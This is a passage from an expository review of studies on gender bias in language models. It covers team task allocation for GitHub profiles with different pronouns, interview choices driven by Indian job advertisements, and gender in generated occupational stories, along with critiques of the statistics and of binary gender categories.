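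Parziale and colleagues collected GitHub profiles each January from 2021 to 2025, keeping those with an English biography, a recognised set of pronouns and a location in the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. They sampled 1,000 of these and divided them into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each country. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat) acted as recruiters. For each group, the model had to choose exactly six people and give each of them one task from the list. The three models each went through all the groups ten times, producing 3,000 teams in total.

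Real profiles differ in many ways besides pronouns, so the researchers used regression to estimate the effect of pronouns while holding other characteristics constant. These included country, years of experience, the length and tone of the biography, and mentions of things like databases or programming languages.

The design can show whether a model treats people differently when it assigns work, but it can't directly test McKenna's idea of a pink task. Each person got only one task per run, so nobody could get the same chore repeatedly, and the experiment didn't measure what anyone gained from a task.

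### Who got onto the teams

Parziale and colleagues report the selection results as *odds ratios*, always in comparison with he/him profiles. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The models chose six people out of ten, so an average candidate had odds of 6 to 4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.04 multiplies those odds by 0.04. The result is 0.06, which is a chance of about 6 per cent instead of 60.

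| Pronouns in the profile | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | 0.79* | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| they/them | 0.04* | 0.18* | 0.04* |
| she/they | 1.14 | 0.80 | 2.89* |
| any/all | 2.50* | 0.36 | 72,306 |
| she/her/they/them | 25 million | 0.07* | almost 0 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from he/him.)

Otherwise average they/them candidates had a chance of about 6 per cent with GPT and Claude and 21 per cent with DeepSeek. The she/her effects are much smaller. Only GPT's result is significantly below 1, which corresponds to a chance of about 54 per cent. Someone who compared only women with men would have found a modest bias in one model and no significant difference in the other two, and would have missed the largest effect in the data.

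The word "they" can't be the whole explanation, because people who listed she/they did about as well as he/him candidates, and better with Claude. Parziale and colleagues suggest that models may interpret mixed pronouns differently from a single set. That may be right, but it is odd that "they" would hurt candidates so much on its own and not when listed with "she". It would be worth ruling out a data-processing error before building on the result.

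Parts of the paper's introduction don't match its results. Parziale and colleagues write there that the models consistently favoured he/they candidates, but they report no significant difference between he/they and he/him in any model. He/they candidates did significantly better than they/them candidates in all three models, and better than she/her/they/them candidates with DeepSeek. They also write in the introduction that Nigerian candidates were at a disadvantage and British ones at an advantage. In the results, Nigerians had higher odds than Americans in all three models (1.46, 1.54 and 1.39), and British candidates did worse than Brazilians and Nigerians in every model.

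### How few people the rare pronouns represent

An odds ratio of 25 million suggests that the estimate is unreliable. Such a number can arise from *perfect separation*, which happens when a model makes the same choice about everyone in a small category. If GPT picks the only person with certain pronouns in all ten runs, the best estimate of the odds is infinite, and the software stops at a huge number. Parziale and colleagues write that they checked for perfect separation and found none, but their interval for the odds ratio runs from zero to infinity.

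The three results for she/her/they/them seem to come from a single person, whom GPT chose every time, Claude never and DeepSeek once in ten. One success in ten gives odds of 1 to 9, and dividing that by the average odds of 1.5 gives 0.07, which matches the published ratio. The width of DeepSeek's interval also fits this explanation.

They/them profiles were more common, but the published margins of error suggest there were only about 20 to 30 of them. Each appeared ten times per model, and the regression treated every appearance as separate evidence. If a model made the same choices in every run, ten runs would contain no more information than one, and the real margins of error would be about three times (the square root of ten) as wide as the published ones.

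The they/them result would still hold after this correction. The gap between they/them and she/her is 9.8 to 11.6 standard errors, depending on the model, and a third of that is still above the usual cutoff of about 2. GPT's result for she/her would fall from about 4.5 standard errors to 1.4, which is below that cutoff. The models probably varied somewhat between runs, so the right correction is likely to be smaller.

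The other weakness is that nobody changed the pronouns on a profile to see whether the model's choice changed, and more careful statistics can't fix that. With so few they/them people, anything else they had in common could have made the models less likely to pick them, and counting keywords in a biography would miss much of it. An earlier study by Nakano and colleagues, whose design Parziale and colleagues extended, did run this kind of test for location.

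In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested the effect of pronouns. They followed each of 25 gender-neutral names with "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them", and attached them all to the same 120 résumés. They then asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether to hire the person, how qualified the person was and what to pay.

The they/them candidates were not at a consistent disadvantage. In hiring, the models showed no clear pattern between they/them candidates and men, and generally rated the they/them candidates as the most qualified. On pay, two models favoured men over they/them candidates and three did the reverse.

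Gerszberg and colleagues tested even older models than those in the team-building experiment, and the two studies share no models, so their results don't strictly conflict. They also asked a different question, having the models judge one candidate at a time with no need to reject anyone. A recruiter who must reject four people out of ten can turn a very slight preference into a rejection every time, just as a translator that always picks the most likely pronoun turns a slight lean into "he" in every sentence.

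### Whether women got the supportive work

Parziale and colleagues sorted the 56 task descriptions into Masood and colleagues' categories and calculated *relative risk ratios*, which compare each kind of work with coding, the work the models assigned most often. If 20 he/him candidates get requirements work for every 100 who get coding, a ratio of 0.46 for she/her means that about 9 she/her candidates get requirements work for every 100 who get coding.

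Parziale and colleagues conclude that communicative and supportive tasks went disproportionately to women, and technical or visible tasks to men. Most of their ratios for she/her candidates do not match this conclusion.

| Kind of work, relative to coding | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0.46* | 0.03* | 0.15* |
| Organisational | 0.66* | 0.19* | 0.24* |
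| Clerical | 0.65 | 0.14* | 0.07* |
| Supportive | 0.14 | 0.16* | 0.47 |
| Information-seeking | 0.92 | 0.21* | 0.35* |
| Collaboration-heavy | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Intellectual | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.12* |
| Software | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.30* |
| General software | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.22* |

Nearly all the ratios are below 1, including those for clerical and supportive work. She/her candidates got more coding tasks per clerical or supportive task than he/him candidates did. The only significant ratio above 1 is Claude's for general software work, which is not stereotypically feminine. The paper reports no significant result for communicative work relative to coding.

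Since every ratio is relative to coding, she/her candidates could have received more supportive work overall if they had also received far more coding. With DeepSeek, though, they would have needed to get coding more than six times as often as he/him candidates, which would contradict the other half of the conclusion, that technical work went to men. A count of how many people with each set of pronouns got each kind of task would be easier to interpret.

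In the 2023 experiment, DeepL translated the task of eliciting requirements with "he" only 6 per cent of the time, but in 2026 all three models moved she/her candidates away from requirements work and towards coding. Neither result refutes the other, because the two experiments measure different things and the 2026 category contains three tasks. Together, they show that the pronoun one system writes for a task does not reliably predict whom another system will choose for it.

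Support for the stereotype comes from follow-up tests that compare types of non-coding work with each other. With Claude, she/her candidates were more likely to get communicative work or documentation than intellectual work. With GPT, they were more likely to get collaboration-heavy work than version control (managing successive versions of the code). DeepSeek's ratios for supportive work (0.16) and requirements (0.03) imply that she/her candidates leaned towards supportive work over requirements. Parziale and colleagues reverse this last comparison in their text, along with the one between software work and requirements.

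Other follow-up test results go against the stereotype. DeepSeek's she/her candidates were more likely to get software work than clerical work, and GPT's were more likely to get software work than requirements work.

With so many possible pairs, some will differ by chance. Parziale and colleagues write that they corrected for this, but they count differences as small as 1.97 standard errors as significant, which would be right only for a single test. Claude's preference for communicative over intellectual work, at 2.12 standard errors, wouldn't be significant after correcting for even two tests. The regression for tasks also had trouble converging in some cases, although the researchers say the estimates stayed stable.

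The organisational result is the best evidence for part of their conclusion. All three models gave she/her candidates significantly less organisational work relative to coding, and the category consists of two tasks related to project management. This resembles what Bircan and colleagues found at a bank-like institution, where junior women led fewer projects. But Garcia and colleagues had suggested that people might see leadership and coordination as pink tasks, in which case the models would have spared women some of the pink work. Calling the category feminine or masculine doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because that depends on whether organising a project gets people promoted.

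To explain the task results, Parziale and colleagues suggest in their discussion that a model interprets technical skills differently depending on who has them, so that the same keywords lead to a technical role for a Brazilian and a non-technical one for a Nigerian. They fairly describe this section as reflections and hypotheses, since the published regressions don't test the explanation. A test would need a term for the combination of a keyword with a country or pronoun, but the results list only separate effects. Some of those effects are also inconsistent with the explanation. GPT gave Nigerian candidates less clerical work relative to coding (0.26), and DeepSeek gave them more software work (12.0).

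The task results for they/them candidates rest on even less data. Parziale and colleagues write that the models consistently excluded these people from leadership work. But GPT and Claude chose they/them candidates so rarely that each model probably gave them little more than a dozen tasks in all its runs, spread over 14 categories. The only significant they/them ratio in the paper is DeepSeek's for software work, at 48.

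### Newer models

Parziale and colleagues chose their three models partly because they were cheap to run. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small models from 2024, well behind those that companies now use, and the researchers call for tests on newer ones. Most of the recent evidence comes from résumé studies, which test hiring rather than the division of work.

In these studies, the disadvantage for women in selection has mostly disappeared or reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared male and female versions of résumés in thirteen models. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured women on Japanese résumés. Telling the models to ignore gender made no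 meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the effect. That supports Parziale and colleagues' advice to hide identity from the model, at least for selection.

Being chosen more often doesn't guarantee equal treatment afterwards. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history and skills the same. Five models, among them GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. The jobs they recommended for men leaned only slightly more towards management. Some of the pay gap came from adjectives the researchers had added to fit gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter,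 but in only one of the four when they played a senior expert.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate fairness, includes a small test that is closer to task allocation. A Mistral model from May 2026 was asked which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the manager and which was the assistant. With little randomness in its output, 82 per cent of the answers were ambiguous, 14 per cent made Elena the manager and 4 per cent made Philippe the manager. Adding a detail meant to favour Elena raised her share to 50 per cent, and adding one meant to favour Philippe raised his to 42 per cent. With more randomness, the detail meant to favour Elena no longer put her ahead.

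Each version had only 50 answers, so the percentages are rough. But if the result depends this much on the context and the settings, the single prompt in the team-building experiment is a narrow basis for general claims about who gets which work.

### The case against two categories

Keita and colleagues used only she/her and he/him, and acknowledge that their study doesn't cover non-binary people. Studies of gender bias in language technology usually make the same choice. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviewed 176 of them. Of the 126 papers in the first sample, 118 treated gender as two categories, as did 41 of the 50 in a later sample. About half the papers in each sample never explained what they meant by gender.

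Devinney and colleagues argue that the two-category model of gender is false because some people are neither men nor women, some change category, and many cultures recognise more than two genders. They prefer the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of *gender performativity*, which holds that gender is something people do through repeated acts that others learn to recognise, such as telling people which pronouns to use. Under this theory, gender can vary between places and over a person's life, so a researcher who treats it as a fixed property is making a questionable assumption.

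They also argue that the model does harm, because a system built on two categories can misgender people or leave them out, and might automatically reject their job applications. If the they/them figures in the team-building experiment hold up, they would be an example of that last harm.

Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". If every new dataset follows the last one for that reason, the same people will continue to be left out. Researchers do study bias against them, but *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) points out that this work usually goes under a separate LGBTQIA+ heading, while research on "gender bias" compares women with men.

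Using two gender categories is defensible in research on stereotypes. The belief that women should take the notes is a belief about women and men, so a study of that belief can use the same categories, even if they don't describe everyone. Two categories are much harder to defend in a study of who gets a job or a task, because a system can also turn down people who fit neither category.

A sliding scale from masculine to feminine is open to the same objection. Devinney and colleagues criticise these scales for treating the two as opposites. On such a scale, they/them would naturally fall in the middle, which would predict selection odds between those for she/her and he/him. In the team-building experiment, the odds for they/them were far below both.

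*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) extends the criticism from categories of people to measures of bias. Its main examples are methods that represent words as lists of numbers and measure the distances between them. These methods reduce bias to one score, which can't distinguish a stereotype from an insult or from a group's near-absence in the text. A single score for each model in the team-building experiment would have a similar problem, because it would combine the they/them candidates, who were rarely picked for the teams, with the she/her candidates, who were picked and given a different mix of tasks.

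### Measuring a small group

About a fifth of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first sample, and a third in the second, acknowledged that gender isn't binary but still used two categories. Some gave practical reasons. One group couldn't fit singular "they" into its method and found too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". Another had statistics for only two genders. Others included "they", but the models tended to process it as a plural, so the results weren't comparable with those for "he" and "she".

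The shortage of data is a serious problem for studies of real profiles. With 25 people and a typical selection rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. A sample that small can reveal a fall to 6 per cent, but not one to 54 per cent, which is what GPT's she/her result amounts to. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 people, and running the same 25 through a model ten times doesn't narrow it.

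Researchers can find more people outside "he" and "she" if they look for them. *Interact and React* (2025) examined GitHub users who contribute to React, a tool for building user interfaces, and found 566 whose profiles declared a non-binary gender. It found fewer women by the same method, which suggests that women seldom state their gender in their profiles. People who state their gender may differ from those who don't, which also affects the she/her profiles in the team-building experiment.

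Devinney and colleagues describe a similar fix in their earlier work on news articles. Their third category, meant for people who were neither men nor women, had filled up mainly with references to mixed groups, so they collected text from another source that had enough non-binary people in it.

An experiment that swaps pronouns avoids the shortage. Gerszberg and colleagues combined 25 names with 120 résumés to produce 3,000 they/them applications for each question. This method measures how a model responds to a label on an otherwise unchanged résumé, so it misses other ways in which the profiles of people who use that label may be distinctive. Pronouns are also an imperfect sign of gender, since people who use the same pronouns don't all share a gender.

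Researchers could easily add the swap to the team-building experiment by running each group again and changing only one person's pronouns. The original 3,000 decisions cost Parziale and colleagues about $30.

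## Job advertisements and generated stories: office skills and a changed default

Job advertisements describe work in employers' own words, so researchers can use them to study gender associations without relying on their own list of tasks. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 English-language advertisements that were active on India's National Career Services portal between July 2020 and November 2022. They gave each advertisement to six small open models from 2024 and asked each model to choose between two applicants for an interview, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", who had the same skills and background.

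### Who got the interview

The researchers ran the test twice, changing which applicant the prompt named first. The last column is the average of the two runs.

| Model | Women chosen, "Mr. X" first | Women chosen, "Ms. X" first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
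| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Ministral almost always chose whoever came first in the prompt. When "Mr. X" came first, it tended to choose the woman only if the advertisement asked for a woman, as about 1 per cent of advertisements did. Its 1.4 per cent rate of choosing the woman is therefore very little evidence of how it associates gender with work.

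In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results, three of the six models chose women more often even when "Mr. X" came first, and only Qwen and Llama 3.1 clearly favoured men when the two orders were averaged. These figures don't support their statement that most of the models tend to favour men.

They used Llama 3.1 for the rest of their skills analysis because its rate was fairly balanced and hardly changed with the order. It also declined to choose in about 6 per cent of cases, more than any other model. A stable total doesn't prove that the individual choices were stable, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

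*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had models judge candidates one at a time, and the same version of Llama 3.1 slightly favoured women, whose callback rate was 0.84 percentage points higher than men's. In about 86 per cent of the 48,048 pairs, the man and the woman got the same answer, which the Indian experiment didn't allow. Where the answers differed, the woman got the interview 53 per cent of the time. The advertisements were American and the candidates had full names, so the form of the question may not be the only reason the two experiments had different results. Still, the 41 per cent figure comes from one particular question, and another question could easily have put women ahead.

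### From advertisements to skills

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi linked Llama 3.1's choices to skills in two ways. The first used 37 skill categories from earlier research on the same portal, where employers list required skills in a separate field. That research represented each skill as a list of numbers, with similar lists for skills that appeared in similar contexts, and grouped skills whose lists were close. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then used a regression to estimate how much each category changed the probability of choosing the woman, holding constant factors such as education, experience and the type of job.

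Career counselling raised the probability by 7.6 percentage points, writing by 5.6, recruitment by 4.1 and basic office software by 1.9. Several categories lowered it by 1.6 to 4.5 points, including web development, computer hardware, banking, accounting, sales and management, and cooking and hospitality.

The second method used single words from the title and description. The researchers gave more weight to words that were frequent in one advertisement but rare in the others. They then used a *lasso*, a form of regression that drops words adding little to the prediction. The remaining words explained about half of the variation in advertisements held back for testing. A further regression gave each word a score for its association with women or men.

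A word's score isn't a direct measure of a task, because it can reflect anything else shared by the advertisements containing that word. The scores correlated only weakly (0.095) with a list of words that employers on another portal used when asking for women. Across broad occupational groups, however, the share of women among Llama 3.1's choices correlated strongly (0.84) with the share of advertisements asking for a woman. There is therefore much less reason to trust the score of any one word than the overall pattern across occupations.

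### Whether one line is enough

In the examples that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi give, the skills that went with women seem to differ from those that went with men in several ways, though the difference should be consistent if all work lay on one line from feminine to masculine.

**Typing and Microsoft Office were associated with women, and VBA and installers with men.** VBA is the programming language built into Microsoft Office, so the two differ mainly in technical depth. Status could also explain the contrast, because programming usually pays better than typing. The researchers treat "installers" as a computing term, but in a job advertisement it could easily mean people who install cables or air conditioning.

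**Mentoring and motivating were associated with women, while managing and supervising were associated with men.** All four tasks involve dealing with people, and none particularly requires technical knowledge. They differ in authority, since a supervisor can usually give orders and a mentor usually can't. The tasks would therefore be close together on a scale of interpersonal content but further apart on a scale of status. The association between words for formal authority and men contrasts with Garcia and colleagues' earlier suggestion that people might see leadership as a pink task.

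**Recruitment was associated with women, and sales and management with men.** Recruiters and salespeople both spend much of their time talking to people. Money may explain the difference, because a woman was less likely to be chosen for advertisements with more words about money and more likely to be chosen for those with more words about communication. Words about politeness also made a woman less likely to be chosen, which is unexpected for a communal trait, but these may only be stock phrases such as "please send your CV".

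Flume was associated with women and Sqoop with men, though both tools move data into Hadoop, a system for storing very large datasets. Flume mainly handles streams of records such as server logs, and Sqoop handles tables from databases. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi interpret these and similar words as a split between data integration for women and big-data infrastructure for men, but each tool fits both descriptions. Neither status nor technical or interpersonal content explains the difference. It seems more likely to come from chance or from something else about the advertisements that mention each tool.

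**The evidence linking agile methods with women is very weak.** In agile development, a team builds software in short cycles and adjusts its plans as it goes. The claimed link is based on the word "Anagile", which is presumably "an agile" with the space missing. A word needed to appear in only ten advertisements to enter the analysis, so one employer could have produced the result by reposting the same typing error.

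Cooking was associated with men in these advertisements. The most plausible explanation is the setting. People usually associate cooking at home with women, but these advertisements were for paid work, and the category also included hospitality. Technical skill and status are less plausible explanations, because cooking isn't technical in the way that VBA is and many kitchen jobs have low status. A feminine or masculine label for "cooks" would have to specify whether the cook is at home or in a hotel.

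Some associations concerned when or where people worked rather than what they did. Remote work, morning shifts and flexible hours were associated with women, and travel and night shifts with men. A task could therefore seem more masculine just because it had to be done at night.

### Pay and gender can come apart

Pay is a rough way to check whether status explains the models' choices. About 36 per cent of the advertisements listed a salary range. To compare models fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's probability threshold for choosing the woman so that every model chose women for half of the advertisements.

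After this adjustment, the jobs for which Gemma chose women paid about half as much as those for which it chose men. With Llama 3, the jobs for which it chose women paid about 16 per cent more, and with Llama 3.1 about 9 per cent less. Gemma and Llama 3 separated women and men by occupation to a similar degree, even though women got the lower-paid jobs on average with Gemma and the better-paid ones with Llama 3. Their scores on the *dissimilarity index* were 38 and 32 per cent. A score of 0 means that women and men got the same mix of occupations, and 100 means no overlap.

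A model can also favour one gender in hiring and the other in pay. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her.

Wording also affects the salaries that models estimate. Keita and colleagues kept the name and pronouns on a résumé fixed and found that, in every test, male-coded descriptions such as "technical lead" produced estimates 1.0 to 2.9 per cent higher than female-coded ones such as "people manager". The résumés also differed in an adjective and another sentence, so the title alone may not be responsible. But a model may assign a lower salary to work described in more communal terms, even when the person's gender stays the same.

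### Women in most of the stories

A model has more freedom when writing a story than when choosing between two applicants. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 2, to write the opening and setting of a story about someone in a given occupation, including the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation for 106 occupations, with each story in a separate conversation so that it could not influence the next.

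The researchers inferred gender from the character's name. Pronouns were less reliable because some stories had several characters and others were in the first person. In a hand check of 3,000 stories, the method was right about 99 per cent of the time.

Across the ten models, women were the main characters in at least 80 per cent of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only five. In every model, the share of men was also lower than US employment figures would imply, by an average of between 14 and 29 percentage points. The main characters were often women even in jobs that people see as neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer.

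When Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories, the ranking was still close to a stereotypical one, which suggests that these models had not reversed the old stereotypes.

### Level and order

The *level* is how often a model writes about women overall, whether it signals gender by a name or by "she". The *order* is which jobs have more women. The level can be much higher while the order still has secretaries at one end and carpenters at the other.

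Chen and colleagues compared the ranking of jobs in the stories with rankings from US employment figures and from an earlier study in which people rated how masculine each occupation was. They measured how closely the rankings agreed with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

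Gemma 2 2B had a tau of 0.74 with the human ratings, so it put about 87 per cent of pairs in the same order as the ratings did. The lowest tau was 0.46, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, or about 73 per cent of pairs. A model's order could be close to that of the ratings even when its share of men was far from what they implied. Gemma 2 9B's share of men was 34 percentage points lower than the ratings implied, but it still put about 85 per cent of pairs in the same order.

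All ten models matched the human ratings better than they matched the employment figures, although for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 against 0.54). Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect stereotypes more than the workforce. Part of the difference could come from the data, because the employment figures combine some jobs that have separate ratings. Writers and authors, for instance, share one figure, so they tie in the employment ranking.

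An invented example shows how level and order affect a binary label. Suppose that for every job, model B's odds of writing about a woman are three times model A's, and that the labels use a cut-off of 50 per cent.

| Job | Women, model A | Women, model B | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 10% | 25% | Masculine | Masculine |
| Lawyer | 30% | 56% | Masculine | Feminine |
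| Accountant | 40% | 67% | Masculine | Feminine |
| Teacher | 60% | 82% | Feminine | Feminine |
| Secretary | 80% | 92% | Feminine | Feminine |

Two of the five labels, those for lawyers and accountants, change only because model B differs in its general tendency to write about women. Every job keeps its place in the order. Someone who saw only the labels might wrongly conclude that model B describes the work of lawyers and accountants differently.

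Llama 3.1 chose women for 31 per cent of the construction jobs in the Indian advertisements and 49.8 per cent of the jobs in personal care and service. A cut-off at 50 per cent would label both groups masculine, despite the gap of nearly 19 points. In the 2023 translation experiment, DeepL used "he" 80 per cent of the time, so the same cut-off would label most of the 56 tasks masculine. If a newer system preferred "she", the cut-off could label most of them feminine, even if testing were still the most masculine task on the list.

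A cut-off can also exaggerate small differences. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covers stories about 25 occupations. With the study's method for reducing bias, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about more women than men in 68 per cent of the occupations and about more men in none. However, the difference in representation across the models was only about 2 per cent. With 24 stories per occupation, 13 women and 11 men would count as female overrepresentation.

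One remedy is to compare each job with the middle of the model's own ranking. In the invented example, the accountant is in the middle for both models, the teacher and secretary are above it, and the other two are below. Before comparing pay, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made a similar adjustment that gave every model the same level. The drawback of both methods is that they remove the level from the results. A model that writes about women in 80 per cent of its stories gives readers a different picture of working life from one that does so in 20 per cent, even if both rank the jobs in the same order.

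### Where the female default comes from

Chen and colleagues suspect that the high share of women comes from the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. To support this, they compare GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, an older model that lacks this extra training and wrote about men in 82 per cent of its stories. The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text, so any of these differences could explain the result.

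*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a more direct test on OLMo 3, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The base version had learned only to predict text. The developers then trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with results a computer could check. The researchers asked each version to write stories about people in 15 occupations, and the requests did not state the people's gender.

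Compared with the base version, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first added stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The first increase is the clearest, and the later ones are small compared with the margins of error, so it's uncertain whether every stage raised the odds. The prompts also differed. The base version was given the opening of a story to continue, while the others were instructed to write one, and this could account for part of the first increase.

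The later training can't be the whole explanation, because the base version already wrote about more women than US employment figures would suggest for nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. The example answers used in the first added stage offer no obvious cause either. They contained 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, but most of their mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure accounts for the increase.

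Across the four versions, the odds that a character was a woman were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists. Relative to artists, the odds were 0.38 times as high for chefs, 0.14 times for programmers and 0.006 times for carpenters. These estimates assume that the differences between occupations are the same at every stage of training, so they can't show whether the order of the occupations changed. But when Gadhia and colleagues looked at each version separately, the occupations that men dominate were still the least likely to have female characters.

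### The default depends on the request

The preference for women in stories about occupations doesn't extend to all stories. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) tested stories built around psychological traits instead of jobs. Men made up between 56 and 65 per cent of the characters, depending on the model. The highest figure was for GPT-4o mini, which had written mostly about women in the occupation stories. Stereotypically female traits reduced the male majority and stereotypically male traits increased it, so the differences between traits followed gender stereotypes, as the differences between occupations had, although the overall majority was now male.

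ChatGPT's stories have also departed from stereotype in some fields. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, cites work by Spillner in which women were overrepresented both in fields that women dominate and in some seen as male.

However, the stories Kazemi and colleagues collected favoured men, even though some came from newer models than those Chen and colleagues tested. The two studies' prompts also differed in subject, medium and language. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to give the same models both sets of prompts.

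## Studies that place tasks on a scale instead of in two groups

Barclay and Sami objected that the pink-task label has only two values and that people may disagree about how to apply it. Replacing the label with a score addresses the first objection, but whether it addresses the second depends on where the scores come from.

### Asking many people for the score

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, 500 adults in the United States rated 25 employment terms on a scale from −10 (breadwinner) to +10 (caregiver). These are terms a job candidate can negotiate for, not tasks, but people could rate tasks in the same way.

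The researchers compared the ratings with 80,000 answers from four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model ranked the 25 terms for equally qualified candidates whose first names and pronouns signalled a woman or a man. The more strongly people linked a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women over men. The correlation was −0.71, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It is negative only because the researchers subtracted the women's figure from the men's.

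The 95 per cent confidence interval is −0.86 to −0.45. The interval is wide because the calculation has only 25 data points, one for each term, so adding raters or queries would hardly narrow it.

Averaging over many raters removes most personal quirks. If individual ratings of a term had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 500 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.2, so another 500 Americans would probably give nearly the same average. Stereotypes are shared beliefs, so a survey of many people measures them directly, while a researcher who labels tasks alone has to guess what other people believe.

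An average can still hide disagreement, since a score of 0 could mean that everyone chose 0 or that half chose −10 and half chose +10. It therefore makes sense to check how well the raters agree before using their scores to judge a model. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) established that human ratings of descriptions of people's appearance were reliable before putting the same question to 16 models.

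Averaging can't remove an assumption that all the raters share. All 500 lived in the United States, and the researchers warn that other cultures may link the same employment terms with different family roles. The ratings also don't measure reward, which is central to McKenna's definition of a pink task. The raters can't know, for example, whether a particular employer promotes people for mentoring.

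A single scale may also miss part of what influences the models' output. A rank correlation of −0.71 means that the ratings account for about half of the variation in the ranks. The models gave technology and equipment a higher priority for men, with an odds ratio of 0.75, the same as for salary increases. The breadwinner role fits the result for salary, but supporting a family has little to do with getting a better laptop. The stereotype of men as technical would explain the equipment result more easily, and the scale doesn't measure that stereotype.

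Researchers can also calculate scores from the model itself, as *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* did for 103,428 words and phrases in 12 models. A model represents each term as a list of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates. The researchers used contrasting pairs of words to define a line from masculine to feminine, then scored each term by its position along that line. In their earlier work, such scores agreed with human judgements and changed little when they used different word pairs. No panel could rate that many phrases, but the method still places each one on a single scale from masculine to feminine.

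### One job in four countries

Kazemi and colleagues asked people about 12 jobs and 10 domestic activities on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The respondents, recruited through Facebook advertisements, were 260 Kenyans, 205 Indians, 200 Nigerians and only 30 Americans.

Other jobs besides secretary also scored differently in India than in the United States. Hairdressing was strongly female in the United States, moderately so in Kenya and Nigeria, and close to neutral in India. The job of waiting tables and tending bar was clearly male in India and close to neutral elsewhere. A list of feminine jobs from one country could therefore mislabel several jobs in another.

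For the United States, scores from only 30 respondents correlated at 0.95 with official figures on who holds the jobs. For India, the correlation was 0.42 over all 12 jobs but 0.89 for the five in the formal sector. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the gap to official surveys that miss much of women's informal work. The respondents may also have been wrong about some jobs. They were younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some may have known little about who does farm work.

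### One task under two methods

The same study shows how much a task's score can depend on the method. In the media that the models generated, a male main character scored −2, a female one +2, and one with no clear gender 0. On 15 of the 22 activities, the average score for this media was closer to the male end of the scale than the average for the models' direct answers.

| Activity | Asked directly | In generated media |
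|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 |
| Secretary | +0.94 | +0.51 |
| Market farmer | −0.63 | −1.47 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 |

Splitting the scale at zero would change the label of six activities from feminine to masculine: cooking, playing with children, grocery shopping, educating children, subsistence farming and entertaining guests. None would change in the other direction. But three of the six are almost exactly balanced in the media, with scores between −0.01 and −0.08. Calling grocery shopping masculine would give it the same label as market farming, which scores −1.47, and hide the fact that the models' stories about shopping had about as many women as men.

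The other seven activities moved slightly towards women but stayed on the male side. Kazemi and colleagues explain that these scores were already so male that they had little room to go further. This explanation fits legislators but not earning money, which started at −0.67. From the most female activity to the most male, scores spanned 3.19 points in direct answers but only 1.98 in the media. So the models' stories contained more men overall, and their gender balance varied less between activities.

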